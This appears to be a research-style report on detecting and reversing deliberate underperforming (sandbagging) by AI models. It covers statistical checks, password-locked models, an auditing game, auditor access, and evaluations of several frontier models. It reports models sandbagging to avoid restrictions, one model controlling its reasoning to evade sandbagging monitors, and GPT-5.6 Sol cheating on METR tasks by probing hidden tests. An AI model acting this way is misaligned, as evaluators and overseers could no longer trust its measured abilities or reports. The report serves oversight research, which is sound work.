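A person's or model's success rate should fall as questions get harder. People faking an impairment often get this pattern wrong because they have to guess how an impaired person would perform. Orthey and colleagues describe a patient who had to remember a five-digit number for 5, 10 or 15 seconds and then pick it from two options. A five-year-old did better than chance at all three delays. The patient scored at chance after 5 seconds and below chance after 10 and 15, apparently because he thought the longer delays should be harder.

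*Item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing, makes this check precise. It estimates the probability that a model passes question j as

Pⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)))

where θ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The auditor estimates aⱼ and bⱼ from many other models' answers. A *person-fit* statistic then measures how surprising one model's pattern of passes and failures is:

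L = Σⱼ [xⱼ ln Pⱼ + (1 − xⱼ) ln(1 − Pⱼ)]

l_z = (L − expected L) / (standard deviation of L)

Here xⱼ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Suppose a model of a given ability should pass six questions with probabilities of 95, 90, 80, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. If it passes only the three easiest, it scores three out of six and l_z is 0.8. If it fails the easiest question and passes the 20 per cent one instead, the score is the same but l_z drops to −2.0. If it passes only the three hardest, the score is still three but l_z is −7.7.

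In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) flagged runs whose values fell within the lowest tenth of those for 171 ordinary models, which fixes the false-positive rate at 10 per cent. The test flagged 80 to 100 per cent of runs in which a prompt changed a model's behaviour on selected questions, but only 35 per cent of runs in which the prompt changed it on every question, because models in the second group looked like ordinary ones of a different ability. Comparing each model's ability with its own earlier record caught 84 per cent of the runs in that group.

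These figures may not carry over to hidden knowledge, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues were detecting feigned caution. The questions were harmful requests, a "pass" was a refusal, and the prompts told the models to be as cautious as possible. The researchers also warn that a model trained to scheme, rather than prompted, could vary its answers in ways that are harder to catch.

Honest models often score higher on some harder questions than on easier ones. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on medical questions and examined the 15 weakest. Four of those did better on some harder groups of questions than on easier ones. One scored 9.6 per cent on easy questions and 13.7 per cent on medium ones, a gap small enough to be chance. But a strong model, codex-mini, also did better on harder questions, scoring 88.5 per cent on the easiest group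 and 98.1 per cent on the next.

Luo and colleagues suspect that such models respond to the surface format of a question, though they did not establish the cause. Their software also counted any answer in the wrong format as a failure, which could lower scores on easy questions as much as on hard ones. A model may have memorised a famous hard problem from its training text, and questions that people find easy can be hard for a model. If the service routes easy-looking questions to a fast model and hard ones to a reasoning model, the easy ones may get worse answers. The auditor can check for routing effects by fixing the model and effort setting where the service allows it, and for memorisation by writing new hard questions.

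Orthey and colleagues also varied how hard the questions looked without changing how hard they were. Their 73 volunteers pretended to be red-green colour-blind and tried to score near chance. For about half of them, the researchers made the coloured squares more or less transparent, which would make no difference to a simulated guesser. The volunteers' errors varied with the transparency often enough for the test to catch 28 per cent of them, with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

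An auditor could label the same questions "introductory" in one run and "expert level" in another. A model that doesn't know the answers should score similarly in both, though the label might also change how long it reasons. Making questions look harder may prompt deliberate failure. Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009), in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, studied 1,032 people whose claimed injuries or pain were under assessment and found more below-chance scores on sections that seemed harder. However, *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* points out that people who notice how easy such a task is may realise it is meant to catch faking and perform normally. Models' training text probably includes descriptions of these tests, so models could also recognise them and perform normally.

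### Scores that stop at a threshold

A model might also aim for a particular score, such as one just below the level that triggers tighter controls. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues got models to hit target scores, both by prompting them and by training them with password locks. They also prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to fail tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on general tests, and trained password-locked models to hide specific abilities.

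*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier research on ape language, quotes a prompt from the 2024 experiments that told the model to give a wrong answer whenever a right one might provide dangerous information. A model that does so is following an instruction, so these experiments show that models can sandbag, but not whether they would do it unasked. *Lessons from a Chimp* also describes a test that came closer to answering that question. The prompt gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and added that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. The model scored lower than it did without that condition and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

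The auditor can test whether a model is deliberately scoring below a threshold by moving the threshold. If the model scores 80 per cent with no threshold, 48 with a threshold of 50, and 29 with a threshold of 30, its score depends on the threshold. This could be innocent if the model took the threshold as a hint about what the user wanted. A single score near a threshold is much weaker evidence, because a real limit can also produce one. If half of the questions need a tool that the model doesn't have, it will score at most about 50 per cent even if it tries its best.

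Scores that vary too little can also be a sign of deliberate failure. If a model passes half of all questions, its scores on fresh random sets of 100 should typically vary by about 5 points either way. Scores on five such sets would all fall within one point of each other, such as 49, 50, 49, 50 and 49, only about 5 times in 10,000. A model can keep its scores this steady on purpose only if it keeps count, which requires seeing a whole set in one session. If each question comes in a separate session, the model can at most fail a certain share of them at random, and its scores will vary like an honest model's. The auditor needs fresh questions for each set, because an honest model might pass the same 50 every time if the questions were repeated.

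### Failures that appear only in a test

To test whether a model performs differently when a task looks like an evaluation, the auditor gives it the same tasks in three forms. One describes an ordinary job, another says that the task is part of an evaluation of dangerous abilities, and a third adds an unrelated sentence of the same length. The third serves as a control because any extra text can change a model's answers. Even with this control, the word "dangerous" might trigger a filter or cause a model trained to be careful to hold back openly.

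Cacioli's experiment provides a small baseline for honest models. The three models' scores changed by no more than 2.2 points in any subject when the models were told that the test was high-stakes and that people would look closely for errors. Larger models may react more strongly because they are better at recognising tests.

A model may suspect a test even when the auditor wants it to believe that the job is real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation that replayed more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of them, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from several models. In tests of deception and sabotage by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming in AI models, the rate was 41.1 per cent at very high effort and 50.6 per cent at maximum effort. These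 rates don't show that Astra underperformed. But if a model suspects that a task presented as an ordinary job is also a test, it may fail both that version and the one presented as a test, and comparing the two will show no difference.

### Evidence from stated reasoning

The most direct evidence of deliberate failure is a wrong answer that follows reasoning that reached the right one. The evidence is stronger if the reasoning includes a motive. OpenAI notes that it is difficult to tell conclusively from a model's actions alone whether a poor result was intentional, and that the model's reasoning can help.

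This evidence has innocent explanations too. A model may switch answers in its last few steps or copy down the wrong letter, or the answer key may be wrong. The visible reasoning may be a summary that leaves out a late correction. Suspicious-looking transcripts are a poor guide on their own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute auditing game in which investigators who relied heavily on such transcripts wrongly accused all three honest models.

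Developers can read far more of a model's reasoning than their customers can. According to *Sandbagging*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance, such as intentional inaccuracy. The 597 biology transcripts came from a version of Mythos Preview trained only to be helpful, because the normal version's refusals could look like underperformance.

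Outside evaluators have seen frontier models sandbag in staged tests. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini sandbagged when it served their goals (April 2025), and that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also sandbagged (September 2025). *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. By March 2026, Apollo was reporting low sandbagging rates for GPT-5.4, similar to those for the two models before it. The rates may be low because the models sandbag less or because they are better at recognising tests. In May 2026, Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen.

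Clean reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence of honesty, because newer models are better at controlling what their reasoning contains. OpenAI measured how often its models followed instructions about the form or content of their reasoning. When the reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 60.9 per cent. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and then gave the right answer.

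When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, the model could do so without alerting monitors built specifically to detect sandbagging. Transformer quotes the company as saying that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as very worried that Astra is already doing this on safety-related tasks. His job gives his suspicion some weight, but the quoted remark includes no measurements. The UK AI Security Institute looked for unprompted sabotage of AI safety research by Astra and found none, though it cautions that a model may behave differently in a simulation than in real use.

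## Finding out whether the model can do better

Odd errors can make a tester suspect that a model is deliberately underperforming. To check, the tester changes the conditions and sees whether the model does better. A repeatable success rules out a real limit, as long as the new conditions don't supply the ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) would allow a prompt that asks a model to answer as a professional translator, but not one that contains a French–English dictionary.

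Failure proves less, but it is still evidence, and its strength depends on the method. Let p be the tester's initial probability that the model has reached a real limit, and m the probability that the method would miss an ability that is there. After the method fails, the probability of a limit is

p / (p + (1 − p)m)

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the model's poor performance reflects a real limit, and that a method for drawing out hidden abilities misses them 40 per cent of the time. If the method fails to improve performance, the probability of a limit rises to 71 per cent. If a second, independent method with the same miss rate also fails, it rises to 86 per cent. Ten rewordings of one prompt don't count as ten independent methods, because whatever defeats the first will probably defeat the others. To measure the miss rate, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they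 already know, so they have to build such models.

### The order of attempts

A customer should start with changes that take little effort and give the model little help with the task, because gains from those changes are the easiest to interpret.

| Attempt | Main cost | What a gain supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correct settings | A few hours with the documentation, and one test run | A fault or poor default in the software around the model |
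| Clearer prompt | Staff time, and one test run per prompt | A misunderstanding, or hidden instructions that pull the other way |
| Worked examples | More input tokens on every request | The model had the skill but not the expected format or method |
| Tools | A safe place to run code, and longer sessions | A missing resource; without it, the limit may be real |
| More attempts | The price of one attempt times their number, and a way to pick the right answer | An ability that the model has but uses unreliably |
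| More computation | More tokens and longer waits | Reduced effort, or a task that needs long reasoning |
| Fine-tuning, where offered | Correct demonstrations, a training fee and days of work | An ability that prompts did not reach, whether hidden or merely unpractised |

The firm should run all 200 programs under both the old and the new conditions and compare the totals, rather than retry only the 70 that failed in November. If a tenth of the 200 switch between pass and fail every night, about 10 of those 70 will pass on the next run even if nothing has changed. Running all 200 also shows whether the new setting breaks repairs that used to work.

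Trying many prompts creates a similar problem. With the same switching rate, the nightly total typically varies by about three repairs. If the firm tries 16 prompts that make no difference, the best will look five or six repairs better than average. The firm should therefore choose the best prompt using one run and measure its gain on another.

More attempts help if the model succeeds occasionally. If it succeeds with probability p each time, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

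1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds one time in 20 needs 45 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If it fails 100 times in a row, its success rate on that task under those conditions is probably below 3 per cent. The firm can use its automatic tests to pick out the repair that works. On multiple-choice questions, extra attempts provide almost no evidence, since ten random guesses at a four-option question will include the right answer 94 per cent of the time.

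The firm can fine-tune the model on successful repairs from September, as long as it tests the trained model on different programs. Otherwise the model may just memorize the answers.

If any of these steps improves the results, that doesn't show what changed since September, because the assistant may have lacked the helpful setting then too.

### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

The first step in the table can matter more than all the others. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games in which an AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. An agent scores higher if it needs fewer actions, compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8 per cent, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game.

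OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness, the software that connects the model, Sol, to the games. After every action, the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

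OpenAI replaced these two features with settings from its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth of the output tokens. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, ranks models on games that it keeps off the internet, so Sol's official score of 7.8 per cent is not the right baseline for this gain.

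OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. Sol had scored about 35 points lower, and the two settings accounted for 25 of those points. Most of Sol's gap with people therefore came from the test software. The remaining 10 points or so might have reflected a real limit of Sol's or another setting that nobody had found.

OpenAI ran this test itself and has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect with a newer model on non-public games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize compares two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. Each cell in the table gives a run's score and cost.

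| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

A tester with only the Standard harness could have raised the effort to its maximum, seen the score stop at 62.7 per cent, and reported that as the model's limit. But with the adapter, Astra scored over 98 per cent even at medium effort. Higher effort also made the runs cheaper, because Astra needed fewer actions to finish each game. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra had since scored 100 per cent, again only with the adapter.

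### Which settings are fair

According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ARC Prize chose a plain harness to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build software for particular tasks. The official leaderboard originally allowed no custom software and gave every model the same system prompt. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game for which someone had built a harness by hand and zero on an unfamiliar game.

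ARC Prize now accepts both kinds of result for ARC-AGI-3. Its testing policy treats the two harnesses as measuring different things, and it reports their scores separately with clear labels. By default it gives models no extra tools, such as code execution, and it avoids web search in particular because searches could leak the non-public games.

This is a sensible compromise. Someone comparing models from several companies may prefer the Standard harness, because it treats them all alike. The adapter's score is better for finding out whether a model can do better, since a model learns nothing about the rules of a game from being able to remember its own reasoning. The hand-built harness in the Duke test, by contrast, contained some of its builders' own understanding of the game, so the 97.1 per cent was partly due to them.

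Tools fall between these cases. *Continual Harness* describes an agent that runs code in a sealed-off environment and improves its own model of each game as it plays. The agent scored 20.54 per cent for $774, when the best model on the official leaderboard had 1.5 per cent. It started with almost no information about the games, so its builders can't have supplied the solutions. But the model and its software produced this score together, so a customer who uses the model alone shouldn't expect the same result.

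ARC Prize runs each test only once, so small differences like those in the adapter column may be due to chance. Its policy also limits the cost of each run on the non-public games to $10,000. All eight Astra runs in the table cost more, so ARC Prize evidently made an exception. If it had stopped those runs at $10,000, Astra could have looked much weaker.

### Small token budgets and safety reviews

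Some commentators have suggested that a developer could exploit such caps. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners approved by the US government. At the time, *OpenAI Learns to Limbo* discussed a chart that plots the model's scores on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking, against the number of output tokens. The curve for the older GPT-5.5 begins to flatten soon after 100,000 tokens, but Sol's still seems to be climbing at the end. The article suggests that Sol might have matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 with a larger token budget, and that a company that wanted to avoid restrictions could pick a budget that keeps its model's score below a threshold.

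A small budget can make a model look weaker, as Sol did on ExploitGym when it had two hours instead of six. A fixed budget can also hide a newer model's progress if that model makes better use of long runs. But on ARC-AGI-3, Sol did better with far fewer tokens once it had access to its earlier reasoning, so a tester who had only raised the budget would have missed the larger gain.

The evidence that OpenAI did this on purpose is weak. The article's writer says he doesn't know whether it is true. OpenAI published the higher ExploitGym score itself, which is odd for a company trying to make its model look harmless. One of its researchers, Noam Brown, has also publicly asked what budget safety evaluations should use if capability depends on computation. The chart doesn't show what budget government reviewers used. It also doesn't show that Sol would have reached Mythos 5's score, since a rising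 curve can flatten at any point.

Reviewers can protect themselves without settling whether a low score is deliberate. They can keep doubling the budget until the score stops rising by more than its margin of error, or until the cost exceeds what a serious attacker could afford. If they have to stop earlier, they should report the result as a minimum.

### Models with a known hidden ability

We know about the abilities in these examples only because somebody found the conditions that revealed them. To learn how often a method misses a hidden ability, Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid abilities in models. They trained a *password-locked model* to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the model's full performance without the password and compared the result to its performance with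 the password.

Researchers locked models so that they performed well only when given a password, and tested them on code, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, and critiques of faulty code. In most cases, fine-tuning on correct demonstrations worked well. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, probably because a single letter carries little information and is easy to memorise. On code critiques, fine-tuned models never performed as well as they did with the password.

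The demonstrations have to be good. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weak model, as demonstrations, the locked models ended up better than Llama but often far below their real ability. This is a serious problem when testing a model that is better than any available expert, because nobody can write good enough demonstrations. The training also has to overlap with what the model hides. Training on one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, and training on some subjects helped with others even when each had its own password. But training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the locked ones.

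A tester who lacks good demonstrations but can recognise right answers can use reinforcement learning instead. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This often recovered most of the hidden ability on code and critiques. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and so rarely found a right answer. It failed on a model that produced random tokens, because there were no successes to strengthen.

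*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared more techniques. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), both prompting and fine-tuning could restore hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning did so on code generation. Adding steering vectors to the model's internal values failed.

Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that hides an ability for its own reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their locks follow one simple rule and that they trained the hidden skill deliberately, which may have kept it easy to recover. They checked part of this with small models that had been locked from the start of training, which still unlocked but needed two to four times as many demonstrations. The researchers also did not try to protect their models against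 clever prompts, so their results are a poor guide to how often prompting fails.

### The auditing game of December 2025

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether investigators could identify which models were deliberately underperforming, a harder question. They set up a game between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, some of them password-locked, and chose the tests. The blue team had to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how many were sandbagging or how the red team had trained them. For comparison, the blue team had Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model that it knew to be honest.

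In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read the models' answers, try any prompt and examine the models' internal values, but it couldn't train them. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune each model on up to 16 correct demonstrations. It got no feedback on its performance between the phases. The percentages in the table are its stated confidence that a model was sandbagging.

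| Model | What the red team had made | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25%, wrong | 96%, right |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking exercises | 93%, right | 49%, wrong |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switches languages | 91%, wrong | 49%, right |
| Baobab | Honest, but overuses double negatives | 92%, wrong | 92%, wrong |
| Yew | Honest copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that do nothing | 95%, wrong | 95%, wrong |

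The blue team got one of five models right in the first phase and two of five in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar sandbagged more widely than any of the others. Even the team's correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because the team was more confident that Oak was sandbagging on a set of reasoning tasks, where it was not, than on the hacking exercises.

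Most of the first-phase verdicts came from prompting. The team gave the models worked examples and 16 other system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly. Honest models improved, sometimes more than Cedar, although the team had expected irrelevant text not to help them. Different models also responded to different prompts, so the honest reference model couldn't show how large a normal gain was. Reading the answers wasn't enough either, because a sandbagging model could avoid detection by imitating a weaker one.

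The investigators' expectations strongly influenced how they judged Yew, which was the same model as their honest reference, padded to look larger. Because they expected a larger model to do better, they took it as a sign of sandbagging when Yew repeated commands that had already failed.

For each test, the blue team trained the model repeatedly on a single transcript of Claude Opus solving a problem. Cedar's scores rose by roughly as much as it had been hiding, and the team caught it. The same method would have caught Oak, whose score on the hacking exercises rose by about 35 points when Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game. During the game, the team ran out of time to train Oak on those exercises. It trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement on the hacking ones, and became less suspicious. The team gave too much weight to a failed attempt with the wrong method.

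One correct demonstration of the right task restored full performance in both sandbagging models. Demonstrations of other tasks worked on Cedar but not on Oak, which hid only one ability. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had helped in earlier studies, did not restore any performance and lowered most scores.

The game had only one blue team, and both sandbagging models came from the same Llama model, so the scores can't give reliable error rates. The red team had also deliberately given honest models odd habits. In an easier trial game without such habits, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models and accused none of the honest ones.

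### Why removal is easier than detection

Honest models also improved when the blue team trained them. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the reference model gained 10 on some of the reasoning tasks. Most models reached nearly 100 per cent at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

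An honest model usually has some room to improve. It may answer in the wrong format or start with a poor method, and one good example can correct both. Oak's gain includes some of this ordinary improvement. Its password restored only 13 points on the hacking exercises, so about 22 of the 35 points from training were unrelated to the lock. The blue team also kept each model's highest-scoring version from training, which would make gains look somewhat larger by chance.

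To remove underperformance, an evaluator only has to train every model and use the score afterwards, whatever was holding it down. To detect sandbagging, the evaluator has to separate two groups whose gains overlap. Suppose that 1 model in 20 sandbags, and that training produces a large gain in all of those and in a quarter of honest models. The probability that a model with a large gain was sandbagging is then

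0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25) = 17 per cent

The evaluator can improve on this by giving the same training to a comparison model with a similar score and checking whether the suspect model gains much more. But Taylor and colleagues found that an honest comparison model could gain as much as a suspect one. They recommend that developers train away possible sandbagging for now and keep working on ways to detect it. This is good advice for measuring dangerous abilities, but it doesn't help an evaluator find out whether a model is deceptive. That matters because a model that would hide one ability might do other harmful things.

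Training can also raise a model's score by making it worse at following instructions. In *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, a system prompt told a model to sandbag, and fine-tuning restored its performance. The training did this by making the model worse at following its system prompt in general, rather than by making it averse to sandbagging. Likewise, if fine-tuning restores the repairs that the firm's model used to make, the model may now be ignoring an instruction from the provider to keep its edits small.

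### Work since the game

Fine-tuning on correct examples is still the most widely used method, and a strong one, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). Reinforcement learning looks less dependable than it did in 2024. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that it can fail to restore performance in models trained to resist it, while training on good examples succeeds.

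The newer methods mostly change a model's internal values, so they need its weights. Le and colleagues showed that steering can work after all if the tester sets a value instead of adding to it. They compare a model's internal values when it answers honestly and when it sandbags, which gives a direction v that separates the two states. At a few chosen layers, they then replace the model's position along that direction:

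h → h − (h·v)v + t*v

Here h is the list of internal values, h·v is its current position along v, and t* is its position when the model is honest.

The size of the change matters because the lock opens suddenly. In one small model, the locked position was −28 and the honest one was +68. Moving the model to 0 recovered only 26 per cent of the hidden performance, because the lock did not open until about 60 per cent of the way between the two. Moving it all the way to the honest position worked. Across eleven password-locked models, the method recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the gap between locked and honest scores, about as much as fine-tuning. On three models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, it recovered 99, 94 and 44 per cent.

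The method needs only two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging examples. But for the password-locked models, Le and colleagues used the password to get the honest examples. An auditor without the password would first need another way to make the model answer honestly.

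## What access outside auditors need

Few outsiders have the access needed to fine-tune a model or change its internal values. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors should have it. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send requests and read the answers. *White-box* access adds the weights, the internal computation and the ability to fine-tune. *Grey-box* access gives part of this, such as token probabilities. *Outside-the-box* access means information about how the developer built and runs the system, including code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results.

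Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of requests can rule out a failure on an input nobody tried. An auditor who sees only answers also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, which is the problem the firm faces when a security repair fails. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

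*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access, because this shows how the system behaves in practice. The two positions are compatible, since an auditor of a served system needs the service's answers to see what customers received and the model's weights to investigate why they received it.

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no outside audit of a leading closed model that had gone beyond queries and summary documents. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that some evaluators could now read a model's reasoning and had more time, but access was inconsistent and usually lasted days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

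### Questions and the access that would answer them

The table matches each question that outside tests leave open to the access most likely to settle it.

| Open question | Access needed | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone lower the effort setting? | Dated configuration records for each product, plan and group of servers, including temporary experiments | A bug may have applied a different setting from the one on record |
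| Did a router or filter change this answer? | Router and filter logs for that request, with the rules then in force | A restriction trained into the model leaves no entry |
| Did a fault lower quality? | Incident reports and deployment logs | The provider may not have noticed the fault |
| How much can the model do? | A version without safeguards, at every effort level, with tools and a large token budget | The auditor may not find the best conditions |
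| Is the model hiding an ability? | Fine-tuning access or the weights, preferably with the raw reasoning | Honest models also improve with training |
| Why did the provider make a change? | Decision records, staff messages and interviews | Staff may not have written down their reasons |

The router log could settle the firm's dispute. Between September and November, 37 of its 200 programs went from pass to fail. Suppose the log shows that a smaller model answered 34 of those 37 requests in November, but only 8 of the other 163. Rerouting would then almost certainly be the main cause, and the provider would have shown this without revealing any weights.

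Auditors who suspect sandbagging need much deeper access. The table includes training because it restored hidden performance in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, where prompting had failed.

Most proposals for auditors rank access by depth. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels, from queries with minimal information to full white-box access with comprehensive information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels by how much confidence an audit can give. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months with an API that lets them switch safety classifiers on and off. This might cost $300,000 to $600,000, though the paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain. At the next level, which would cost $1 million or more, auditors also read decision records and samples of logs, interview staff, and use the model's internals to look for sandbagging.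 The two highest levels would cost several million dollars a year, and Brundage and colleagues did not expect either to be feasible before 2027.

These rankings suit a regulator worried about catastrophic risks better than a customer with bad repairs. An auditor with the weights but no logs could not explain the firm's results, but might be able to with a one-page list of settings and their dates.

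### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, had unusually good access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave it API access to the final checkpoint (the finished weights) and to a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. METR could also read Sol's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its coding agent, Codex, and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

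METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR measures this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts.

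| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; far beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

If Sol could have solved a task honestly but cheated instead, counting the attempt as a failure understates its ability. Counting it as a success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Excluding attempts where it cheated removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

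Better access alone could not have solved this problem. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so new runs with different instructions might give a clearer result. Those runs would need more time as well as access.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research, and that it fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so it relied partly on the company's own numbers to answer the most important question.

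METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report before publication. METR says it understood the review as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But that understanding was informal, and OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

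There is no sign that OpenAI misused this power, and METR's openness about the terms makes its account more believable. The terms still matter when comparing several such reports, because if companies can block unfavourable conclusions, the published reports may look better than the full set of evaluations would.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was so obvious, and that OpenAI had detected incidents inside the company and shared them. It would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Checking for this takes deep access to a company's internal systems, which evaluators don't usually get before a release. In its later guidance, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes that assessors study a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may be suppressing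 evidence of something worse.

### Independent tests of Claude Fable 5

Most outside testers of Claude Fable 5 had no access to a version without safeguards. The less restricted Mythos 5 was not publicly available, so testers had to decide how to handle questions that Anthropic's filters flagged. In the API, they could count the refusal as a failure or let Claude Opus 4.8 try the question instead.

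On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this choice moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the company Vals AI gave it 93.18 per cent with Opus 4.8's answers included and 55.56 per cent with refusals counted as failures. If both scores come from the same run, Opus 4.8's answers account for about 38 of the 93 points credited to Fable 5. Vals AI's overall index barely changed, from 75.14 to 74.92, so a reader who saw only the index would have missed the problem.

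Artificial Analysis, another testing company, published a blended score in which Opus 4.8 had answered about 8 per cent of the tasks, most of them in science.

Agents' Last Exam tried to separate Fable 5's results from those on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8 per cent. The pass rate was 17.6 per cent on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over and 22.0 per cent overall. These figures are hard to reconcile with the report that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of tasks, because that share would give an overall rate of 21.0 per cent, while a share of about 15 per cent would give 22.0. The tasks Fable 5 handled alone are also not a random sample, because the filter removed particular subjects.

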